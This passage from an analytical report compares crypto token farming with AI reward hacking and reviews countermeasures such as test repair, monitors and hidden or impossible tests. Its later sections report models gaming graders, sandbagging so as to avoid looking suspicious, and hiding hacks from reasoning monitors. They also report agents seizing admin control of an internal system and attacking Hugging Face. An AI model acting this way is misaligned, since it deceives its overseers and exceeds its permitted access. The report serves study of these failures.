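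Al-Chami and Clark had no list of bots to check against, so they couldn't tell how many of the lost completions came from farmers. They found that users strongly preferred cheap tasks, a preference they considered typical of farming. But an ordinary person may also refuse to spend $5 on points of unknown value.

Better evidence of automation comes from a separate $500 pool, from which users could claim one cent or two and a half cents each day. The pool lasted 12 hours on the first day but only 28 minutes on the seventh, with about 1,500 claims in the first two minutes. The next day the company refilled it three hours late, and apparently limited the rate of requests and made users wait between claims. The pool then lasted 2 hours and 41 minutes, but only 27 minutes the day after. Few people would rush to claim one cent by hand, but a script can claim it for thousands of wallets. The exact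 timings are less reliable because the company's servers blocked some requests and the blockchain program that paid the claims combined several of them in one transaction.

### When a bad measure suits the designer

A company that discovers it has been paying bots may not want to announce it. Al-Chami and Clark describe a dilemma. The company can admit that much of its past activity came from bots and upset its partners, investors and genuine users, or it can keep quiet and appear to lose most of its users when the bots leave.

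Suppose a network reports 500,000 monthly users, but only 50,000 are real. A perfect bot filter would remove no real users, but it would cut the published figure by 90 percent. If rival networks kept their bots, the network would also fall below them in the rankings. A manager who installed the filter would have to explain the drop, when they could have reported growth by leaving the bots alone.

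Al-Chami and Clark think other people's interests are mixed too, though they base this on their own judgement and not on interviews. Investors want accurate figures when they buy into a project and flattering ones when they sell. Developers also want accurate figures when choosing a network to work on, but they benefit from impressive ones once they have joined. The companies that build applications on a network have the clearest reason to oppose farming, because they need real customers.

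Louround, a co-founder of the research group Redacted Research, made a similar criticism of Kaito. He argued that projects used unfiltered views and engagement to impress investors and exchanges, so nobody involved wanted to fix the score. His example was Loud, a project whose share of attention reached 60 percent. Its token's total value peaked at $30 million and fell to $1.4 million within two weeks. Buyers can easily settle for the wrong measure. CommunityOne criticised the posts as junk, then told projects to consider a campaign successful if each participant wrote at least 11 of them a month.

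Kaito may not have wanted the spam. It tightened its rules at least twice, which angered some of its users. But Kaito and its customers could show off a busy leaderboard while other X users had to scroll past the posts, and X, rather than Kaito, ended the program.

### Cheap writing and automated grading

Platforms were paying tokens for posts before language models could write well. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) examined Steemit, a network that rewarded authors according to other users' votes. More than 16 percent of the transfers in its data went to voters suspected of being bots, and large shareholders lent bots their voting power for profit. Bots could vote for articles at the time, but could not easily write ones that people would mistake for thoughtful posts.

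Now it can, and this lowers the cost of farming. If a post takes someone ten minutes and they value their time at $12 an hour, it costs $2, and a shared pool of $100,000 attracts up to 50,000 posts. If a language model writes each post for one cent, the same pool attracts up to ten million. (These prices are illustrative.) As at LooksRare, the pool limits what the sponsor spends but not how much everyone else has to read.

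Accounts with a following are still scarce, which helps explain why Kaito came to rely more on reputation. CommunityOne found that competitive creators usually had more than 5,000 followers. Relying on reputation makes farming harder, but it also penalises thoughtful newcomers, who may have only a good post to offer.

Automation can quickly take over an open program even when nobody pays for the output. X lets volunteers write Community Notes, which add corrections or context to posts, and in July 2025 it began accepting notes written by AI. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. These notes may well be useful, since X shows a note only after enough users have rated it helpful.

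Kaito also used software to grade posts, and had little choice given how many there were. The software caught the crudest spam, as CommunityOne agrees, but it let through "professional junk", which was long, neatly spaced text with pictures and little substance. People can get that kind of polish from a language model with almost no effort, so it is no longer a sign that they made one. Developers who use one AI model to grade another's work during training face the same weakness.

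Grading posts one at a time adds to the difficulty, because a post that reuses a format might pass as original on its own. The repetition is obvious only to someone who compares several campaigns. CommunityOne found a creator who appeared on 20 leaderboards, and it described mercenaries reusing one format across 20 campaigns.

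## What the cases share, and how an AI agent differs from a token farmer

Uniswap's rule checked one fact about each wallet, while Kaito's used software to judge whether a post was insightful. Other designers tried money, time, votes and secrecy.

| Program | Wanted | Measured | How people gamed it | Countermeasure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | Past users as owners | Whether a wallet had called its programs | They couldn't, because the rule came afterwards | An unannounced snapshot | People began farming other projects in advance |
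| Arbitrum | Votes spread among real users | Transactions, active months and money, per wallet | Many small wallets | A cap and a search for linked wallets | Many linked wallets still got paid |
| Hop | Early users of the bridge | Volume and starting date, per wallet | The same money sent through many wallets | A minimum volume and pay for reporting farmers | A farm's owner reportedly offered a bribe |
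| LayerZero | Users who would stay | Fees paid, per wallet | Many wallets making cheap transfers | An amnesty, a bounty and a minimum allocation | Few confessions and a flood of hasty reports |
| ZKsync | Committed human users | Average balance and signs of a human owner | Farming with enough money in each wallet | A secret rule | Farmers can now study the published rule |
| Optimism Retro Funding | Useful public work | Votes, then usage figures | Openings for vote trading, but no proof that anyone used them | New voting rules, then formulas | The foundation paused the program |
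| LooksRare | A busy marketplace | Trading volume | Trading with oneself | Higher fees and smaller rewards | Less wash trading, but still most of the volume |
| Blur | Easy selling | Bids near the lowest asking price | Bidding only for points | Bidders had to buy if a seller accepted | Sellers benefited while the bids lasted |
| Aster | A busy exchange | Volume, fees, holding time, profits and losses | Suspected wash trading, which outsiders can't check | Hidden weights and hourly netting | Traders' volume remained unverifiable |
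| Kaito | Thoughtful posts | A software score | Mass replies and polished filler | Weekly limits and reputation requirements | Spam continued until X ended the program |

### Cheap signals

Wherever people could easily produce a signal without the quality it was meant to indicate, they produced it in bulk. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school selected pupils by counting books, parents could fill an attic with cheap, unread ones.

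Blur is the main exception, because farmers' bids there carried risk and helped sellers. Halaburda and colleagues contrast rewards for useful inputs, such as these bids, with rewards for ordinary use, which work like a discount. A discount may bring in more users, but it doesn't improve the service.

A measure can also fail when nobody games it. Uniswap's users had no reward rule to game, yet many soon left. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal.

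In the regressional variant, the measure is partly noise, so the highest scores are partly luck. If users' commitment and the noise in a project's measure both follow a bell curve with the same spread, wallets that score four points above average will tend to be only two points above average in commitment. In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary users breaks down at extreme values. Someone with 20 transactions is probably more committed to a network than someone with five, but a wallet with 20,000 is probably run by a script.

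The causal variant arises when the designer changes the measure without changing the goal. For example, a network that starts recording each transfer as two transactions will double its transaction count without gaining users. In the adversarial variant, the failure comes from other people pursuing their own aims. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the reward as adding the measure to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for a way to raise the measure that the designer overlooked, which at Arbitrum was using more wallets.

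These problems need different remedies. A perfect Sybil filter would stop one person from posing as many users, but it would not address luck or extreme values.

### Steps, caps and the cost of reaching the bar

People can use steps and caps to decide how much activity to produce and when to open another wallet, but only if they know where the steps and caps are, and Hop's farmers did not.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people, who can then alter their records, though doing so reduces their payoff. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, a rejected person will alter their record to gain acceptance whenever the reduction is less than 2. The designer does best by setting a higher threshold than it would for unaltered records, as the bank did when it expected applicants to inflate their credit scores by ten points.

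Raising the threshold for a reward works only if the people the designer wants to exclude start further from it or find it harder to reach. A farmer's new wallet and a newcomer's new wallet both start empty and pay the same fees, so requiring more transactions excludes them equally. Hardt and colleagues had more success filtering spam reviews on a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change many features of a message, but removing the link to malware defeats its purpose. With only rough estimates of how hard each feature was to change, a filter that anticipated gaming outperformed a standard one once spammers gamed the system slightly. Farmers have a similar weak point, since they usually want to gather their proceeds in one place, but they can wait until after the snapshot to do it.

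Thresholds also affect who cheats. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which is reliable but takes more effort, or manipulate their record, which is easier but may fail. Those just below the threshold choose manipulation because they need only a little luck. A rule with many thresholds puts more people in that position.

Stricter rules also burden honest people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) found that making a rule harder to game widens the gap between the burdens that disadvantaged and advantaged groups face in passing it. Kaito's reputation requirements similarly put new writers at a disadvantage because they had no following.

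### When the best way to score is to do the work

People can pursue a score through useful effort as well as by gaming it. A pupil who studies because of an exam is responding to an incentive, just as a cheat is. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a designer can get people to choose the useful kind of effort.

In the paper's main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds two points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds three to the homework score alone. Cheating or copying is therefore the fastest way to raise a single score. But if the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds two points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only one and a half. If every hour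 of an activity adds the same number of points, studying is best as long as each score counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

Now suppose an hour of studying adds only one point to each score. The pupil can get the same scores with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the other 20 minutes to raise them further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make the pupil study.

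Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Chen and colleagues' theorem about splitting and merging gives a separate reason to use a linear rule. A designer doesn't need steps or caps to direct one person's effort, though they may serve other purposes, such as spreading votes widely.

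Token projects should reward several things that genuine use produces together but a farmer has to fake separately. This approach fails when one script can fake all of them for a few cents, as it could with most of the activities on Arbitrum's list. LooksRare had a worse problem because traders could create volume more easily by trading with themselves than by finding a buyer.

### Filters and secrets

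There is less evidence that filters changed farmers' methods than the stories suggest. Kaito's users did move from mass replies to tidy, empty posts, but the comparison of farms at Hop and LayerZero was inconclusive.

Some filters simply reduced farming. The minimum balance in one quest program seems to have done so, because farmers could not avoid it by making their wallets look less alike. A filter that looks for traces of farming gives farmers a reason to remove those traces, whereas a higher cost per claim deters farmers even when they know about it.

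Keeping the rule secret also becomes less effective over time, as it did for airdrops. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy generally unreliable because outsiders can work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that it favours insiders. An AI model may learn a hidden rule much faster than a token farmer if it gets thousands of scored attempts.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

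Most designers also wanted several things but could measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment. Its main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher even gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

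Take a teacher on a fixed salary who spends 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on everything else. A bonus for test scores persuades the teacher to work 44 hours, with 36 on tested skills and 8 on the rest. If each kind of teaching makes the other more valuable, so that we can measure the benefit by multiplying the hours, it falls from 400 to 288. The school gets more work and worse teaching. (The hours are only illustrative.)

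Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure one task well. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for the measurable one should be. Employers can also assign the easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, or restrict distractions instead of paying more for results. A fixed wage works for teachers who will teach without a bonus. The nearest equivalent for a token project is to offer no reward, which would keep its organic users and lose its farmers.

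### A model of reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI, using the idea of an incomplete contract, one that leaves out some of what the employer wants. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among *N* qualities of its work, such as accuracy and brevity, but the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent behaves as if each quality had this weight:

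- λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation covers it.
- (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the evaluation leaves it out.

Here *w*ᵢ is what the quality is worth to the developer and *r*ᵢ is the reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the developer's aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but the evaluation covers only one. With *w* = *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the covered quality has a weight of 1 and the other 0.5. If each quality rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered quality, and total quality is about 5 percent lower than with an even split, which would be best. With λ = 0.9, the agent puts 99 percent of its effort there, and the loss is about 23 percent.

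Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered quality than the developer would want, and that it puts in less whenever both the agent and the developer would give every quality some effort. They also state that the developer is always worse off, but this needs a similar condition, because neglecting a quality that isn't worth any effort doesn't hurt the developer.

The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable under any finite evaluation, but its proof assumes that the evaluation measures some qualities and misses others entirely. A judge who correctly weighed every quality the developer cares about could give the agent a single overall mark without causing any distortion.

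Under the paper's assumptions, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero as an agent gains tools, if spending on evaluation grows too slowly. For example, if every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that builds five checks per tool covers 91 percent of them in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

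Wang and Huang then conclude that reward hacking must get worse without limit. This relies on an unproven link between coverage and harm, and their own model contains counterexamples. Suppose λ is still 0.5, all qualities have the same value, and each covered quality earns the same reward. The loss is then about 5 percent when the evaluation covers half of the qualities but only 0.5 percent when it covers one in a hundred, because so few qualities draw extra effort. The loss would grow if the same total reward were concentrated on fewer qualities. That may be closer to how training works, but the paper doesn't assume it. The paper also gives an intuition but no proof for its claim that better evaluation and better-learned aims reinforce each other.

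Wang and Huang explicitly present their most alarming ideas as conjectures and report no experiments on them. Above some level of capability, an agent might start working to make its output harder to evaluate, and a more capable agent could then serve its developer worse. Token farming suggests that opportunity matters as well as capability. For example, offering a bribe to someone who has reported your wallets interferes with the evaluation and takes very little skill.

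### Whether a trained model wants reward

These models all start with an agent that responds to rewards. Farmers respond because tokens are worth money, and a payment changes what they do without necessarily changing what they want. In training, reward changes the AI model itself, even if the model doesn't want the reward or know it exists.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained systems would probably not seek reward for its own sake. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has not made it want the button pressed. If it cares about tidying, it even has a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so could train it to care about the button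 instead. Training that favours high reward also favours good tidying, so a high score doesn't show whether the robot is after reward or tidying.

Turner later said the argument concerned a particular family of training methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also left open what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already learned about rewards, tests and graders from text, so it can reason about them from the start. Training will strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores.

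*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, reports this happening during part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before it had any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. It also wrote more about hidden checks and how its work would be scored. In one test, this kind of reasoning became more common while the length of its reasoning overall hardly changed.

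Thinking about a grader doesn't always lead to gaming it. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in that part of the training. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about a grader in only about 0.03 percent of the model's turns. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published transcripts show it at all.

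*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beliefs about a grader change a model's behavior. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

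A version of o3 from late in this training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Neither version had received safety training, so these rates do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Both sets of documents also made the earlier version break far fewer promises than before, perhaps as a side effect of drawing attention to honesty.

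This doesn't refute Turner, who had in mind an agent that would give up the task to get the reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. But for someone designing a reward, the late version of o3 already behaves much like a token farmer who has read the reward terms.

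Højmark and colleagues also review findings about other models. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude Mythos models obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Farmers who vary their wallets' behaviour are also trying to avoid suspicion. The testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, much as farmers use past airdrops to infer the next one's rule.

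### What developers can do that token projects cannot

Arbitrum held its airdrop once, and nobody can rerun it without the cap to see what would have changed. AI developers can train two copies of a model that differ in a single belief, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can also look inside a model, whereas a token project sees only its farmers' activity on the ledger. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that were not. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

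These advantages shrink if a model recognises the experiment. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the user because they expected the test to reward that, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. Retraining has a similar weakness, since it may teach a model what graders want in one more situation without changing its habit of doing what graders want.

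Farmers can also leave, and a project can drive them out by paying less. If a wallet costs $20 to run and earns $30, halving the reward ends the farming. A model in training cannot leave. If cheating scores 1 and honest work scores 0.8, halving both scores still leaves cheating ahead, so the developer has to change which behaviour scores better. Fees also discourage farmers from useless activity, while a model's useless actions don't lower its score unless the developer includes a penalty.

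### Many attempts and many copies

Token farmers search for weaknesses separately. They share some discoveries, but when they draw on a shared reward pool, each new farmer reduces everyone else's reward, so they have a reason to keep good methods quiet. A model in training learns from all of its attempts. Suppose an exploit turns up once in 10,000 attempts. A farmer who makes ten attempts will almost certainly miss it, while a training run with a million attempts will find it about 100 times, and each success makes the model more likely to use it again. Training a single model can also help the developer, who can correct that model instead of tracking down thousands of farmers.

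Copying a trained agent is also easy. During training, the developer decides how many copies run, so Sybil attacks like those Arbitrum faced need not arise. They become possible again when outsiders can bring their own agents to a service that pays per account or counts votes. Even honest copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors when they check a piece of work. Agreement among ten copies is therefore much weaker evidence that the work is correct than agreement among ten independent reviewers.

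### When the loss has no limit

LooksRare could lose only the tokens in its pool, however many people traded with themselves. Token rewards could also hurt bystanders, as Kaito's did on X, but most of the direct losses were amounts the projects had already decided to give away. A reward in AI training is just a number, so limiting it does not limit the damage. An agent that can delete files or send money may do serious harm even when its reward is small.

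The case for tolerating farmers is weaker when applied to AI. A model that does useful work only because it expects to be graded is like a Blur bidder, whose offers helped sellers while the points lasted. But the bidder leaves when the points end, whereas a model that believes nobody is checking still has the same access to files and accounts. Højmark and colleagues warn that its behaviour is then no longer anchored to what its developers want.

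### Where the comparison fits

The analogy is closest for capable agents that understand how they are scored and have many ways to produce a passing record. Coding agents are the clearest case because they often know that tests decide their score and can sometimes read or influence those tests. The analogy also fits agents that people use to earn real payments, since an owner who wants the money can farm with an agent as they would with a script.

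The analogy with token farmers is weak for simple systems such as the CoastRunners boat, which had no awareness that anyone was scoring it. Publishing or hiding a rule makes no difference to a system that can't read it, although the system may still learn to exploit the rule's flaws through training. The analogy is also of little use where a check covers everything that matters, as a proof checker does when the only question is whether a precisely stated theorem is true.

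Many models fall in between, and the same model may need different treatment in different settings. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might try to please the user in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a task resembles its training. A developer who has tested it only in conversation would know little about how it behaves as a coding agent.

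## Which countermeasures hold up when the optimizer is an AI model

Token projects could only guess how many farmers their filters had missed. AI researchers can read the code a model wrote, rerun a task with one sentence changed, or set a task that a model can pass only by cheating. They have tried rough equivalents of most token countermeasures, mainly on coding agents, which are the AI systems most like farmers.

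### How often models cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives baseline cheating rates for an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of software and research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

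The released version of o3 behaved similarly. When METR asked it for a fast program, it wrote one that looked up the answer the scorer had already calculated. METR then asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no ten times out of ten. METR's scores did not feed back into o3's training, so cheating brought it no reward. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in this way. METR's explanation for o3's behavior is that it learned to cheat during training and kept doing so when cheating was no longer rewarded.

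Figures for newer models vary widely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results up to September. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December.

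| Model | Test | How often it cheated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | Tried to in about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | Retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Goodhart Labs' benchmark | About 30% | peralice |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Goodhart Labs' benchmark | About 10% | peralice |
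| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gray Swan's tracker | 62.8% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's tracker | 0.8% | Faisal |

These rates can't be compared directly because the tests define cheating differently. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. Gray Swan also counts shortcuts that do damage, such as deleting a file another team was using when asked to free up disk space. Gray Swan's percentages are consistent with 250 total runs, which would mean GPT-6.2 Astra cheated twice.

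The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat less. Models from these two companies had the seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. In one environment built to tempt models, peralice found shortcuts in 57 percent of Fable 5.1's runs and 34 percent of Fable 5.2's. The change is recent. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

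It is less clear whether capability itself makes cheating more common. Rogero cites two comparisons in which stronger models generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception. A third comparison found the opposite. Task difficulty matters too. Some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions, presumably because honest work no longer earns a good score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

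All these figures exclude cheating that nobody noticed. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for suspiciously high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, but only two cases were on both lists. If each method missed cases independently of the other, the total would be about 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them. Both methods probably miss subtle cheating, so the true number could be higher.

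### Repairing the test

ZKsync's balance rule made thousands of nearly empty wallets worthless without anyone having to find their owners. The equivalent for AI is to fix the test so that cheating no longer scores well. METR recommends using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function, instead of punishing the model.

Suppose cheating scores 1, honest work scores 0.8, and a monitor catches cheating with probability *p* and reduces its score to 0. Cheating then averages 1 − *p*, which is more than honest work scores whenever *p* is below 20 percent. Even if *p* starts higher, a model can bring it below that threshold by becoming harder to catch. If the developer instead repairs the test so that the exploit scores 0, hiding the exploit doesn't raise the model's score.

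Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but each fix blocks only one way to cheat. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked commands that agents had used to find answers on GitHub, the agents tried other commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched online for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

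In a far more serious incident, according to Rogero, OpenAI's agents spent over two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They used it first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then revoked the agents' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

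An agent blocked from one way of gaming a test may turn to a system unrelated to the test, so developers need to limit which systems it can access as well as fix the scoring.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

It is unclear from the token record whether filters teach farmers to hide. Google has better evidence on this question for an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on an answer. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

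Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start, and that the 26 percent increase reflects an equal increase in hacks. The figures then work out as follows:

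| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, open hacks fell by only about a tenth while silent ones quadrupled. Judging progress by the 61 percent drop in vocabulary would have given the false impression that the problem was going away.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty affected the hacking itself, because the passage Cheng quotes gives no count of hacks for the comparison run. Hacking might have risen by 26 percent without the penalty too. The run was also small, and Google did not use it to produce any released model.

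This penalty applied to what the model wrote about its work, which the model could change without changing its code, so the result doesn't show that penalties for cheating generally backfire. A penalty for a bad solution is harder to avoid. Rogero cites a 2026 report by the Qwen team, which found that penalising specific patterns of hacking reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

Even a penalty that works can make the remaining cheating harder to measure. Suppose a model cheats crudely 80 times and subtly 20 times, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the crude cases and 10 percent of the subtle ones. It catches 74 of the 100. Now suppose training with penalties reduces the crude cases to 10 and leaves the subtle ones alone. Cheating has fallen by 70 percent, but the monitor now catches only 11 cases, so cheating seems to have fallen by 85 percent. The monitor also used to catch three quarters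 of all cheating and now catches little more than a third. (The numbers are illustrative.)

METR warned in 2025 that training against a monitor can teach models to evade it, citing OpenAI experiments in which strong training had this effect. One alternative is to monitor a model's reasoning without rewarding or penalising it. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to look for cheating in o3's reasoning on 2,752 past requests. OpenAI returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. The high-scoring cases contained reasoning about cheating, but ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed.

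Using one model to catch another resembles a bounty scheme. If a developer trains a monitor by rewarding correct flags without penalizing wrong ones, the monitor will do best by flagging everything. LayerZero's bounty encouraged careless reports for the same reason. METR found that both of its search methods produced very many false alarms, and it relied on people to review the flagged runs.

### Hidden tests and impossible tasks

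If o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the scoring function, hiding the function should help. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might require a program to return 5 while the test accepts only 6. A model that follows the instructions fails, so every pass involves cheating, and nobody has to judge the model's intentions.

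In one set of impossible tasks based on real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent, which it could do only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, partly because a model can hardly match an absurd answer it has never seen. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had become less willing to cheat. Hiding the tests also made legitimate tasks harder, because programmers use tests to find out what is wrong with their code.

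The researchers also gave models a way to stop and report that a task needed human attention. On a set of tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent. Token projects had no equivalent, since a farmer who stopped earned nothing. An AI developer can score an honest report of failure higher than a fake success, at least when it can check that the task was impossible.

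Hidden tests may add less on ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy. It looked for cheating with tests hidden from the agents, AI judges, and checks for edited test files. The judges did well when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden tests added little.

An agent may also find the hidden tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol extract hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. Keeping tests secret from an agent therefore depends on computer security, whereas ZKsync only had to prevent leaks by its staff.

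Training can reveal a hidden rule even if the test is secure. Each pass or fail result gives up to one bit of information, so ten results can, in principle, identify one rule among 1,024.

Developers can avoid this leak by keeping some of their checks only for measurement and never using them as a reward. An airdrop can't do this, because it has to reveal something about its rule when it pays. Developers must also avoid using these checks to choose between models. If they compare 20 versions of a model on a hidden test and release the highest scorer, they are again selecting for whatever passes the test, including any cheating it fails to catch.

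Wang and Huang propose a ratio for deciding which qualities of an agent's work most need extra checks. The developer divides each quality's weight in the agent's behaviour by its true value. If the evaluation and the true value each contribute half of that weight (λ = 0.5), a quality that the evaluation rewards at twice its true value has a ratio of 1.5, and one the evaluation ignores has a ratio of 0.5. If the ratio is high for pleasing the user and low for accuracy, the developer should expect flattery.

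The ranking is useful when each quality responds to effort in the same way, but the paper goes too far in treating any score above 1 as a sign of too much effort. Suppose three equally valuable qualities score 1.5, 3 and 0.5, and each rises with the square root of effort. The agent gives the first only about 20 percent of its effort, less than the one-third it should get, because most of the effort goes to the second.

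### Models that recognise a test

Hidden and impossible tests show how a model normally behaves only if it behaves the same way when it thinks it is being tested. Until recently, models mostly seem to have cheated about as often either way. peralice added one sentence to the start of the tempting task: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 percent.

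peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, tested the one added sentence that had seemed most likely to matter, and used an obviously artificial environment. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the extra sentence, in which case 34 percent understates how often it cheats when it has no suspicion.

If the effect is real, a low cheating rate on tests could mean either that the model rarely cheats or that it recognises the tests. Suppose a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 percent when it doesn't. A developer will measure a rate of about 20 percent if the model recognises half of the tests and 7 percent if it recognises all of them, even though its behaviour in ordinary use is the same in both cases.

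peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a standard programming task with a flawed scorer, which looked less like a trap. There it exploited the weakness, and overall it seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The improvement may therefore be mostly in how it handles obvious temptations.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines what Anthropic published about the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. An AI judge found strong evidence of this in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

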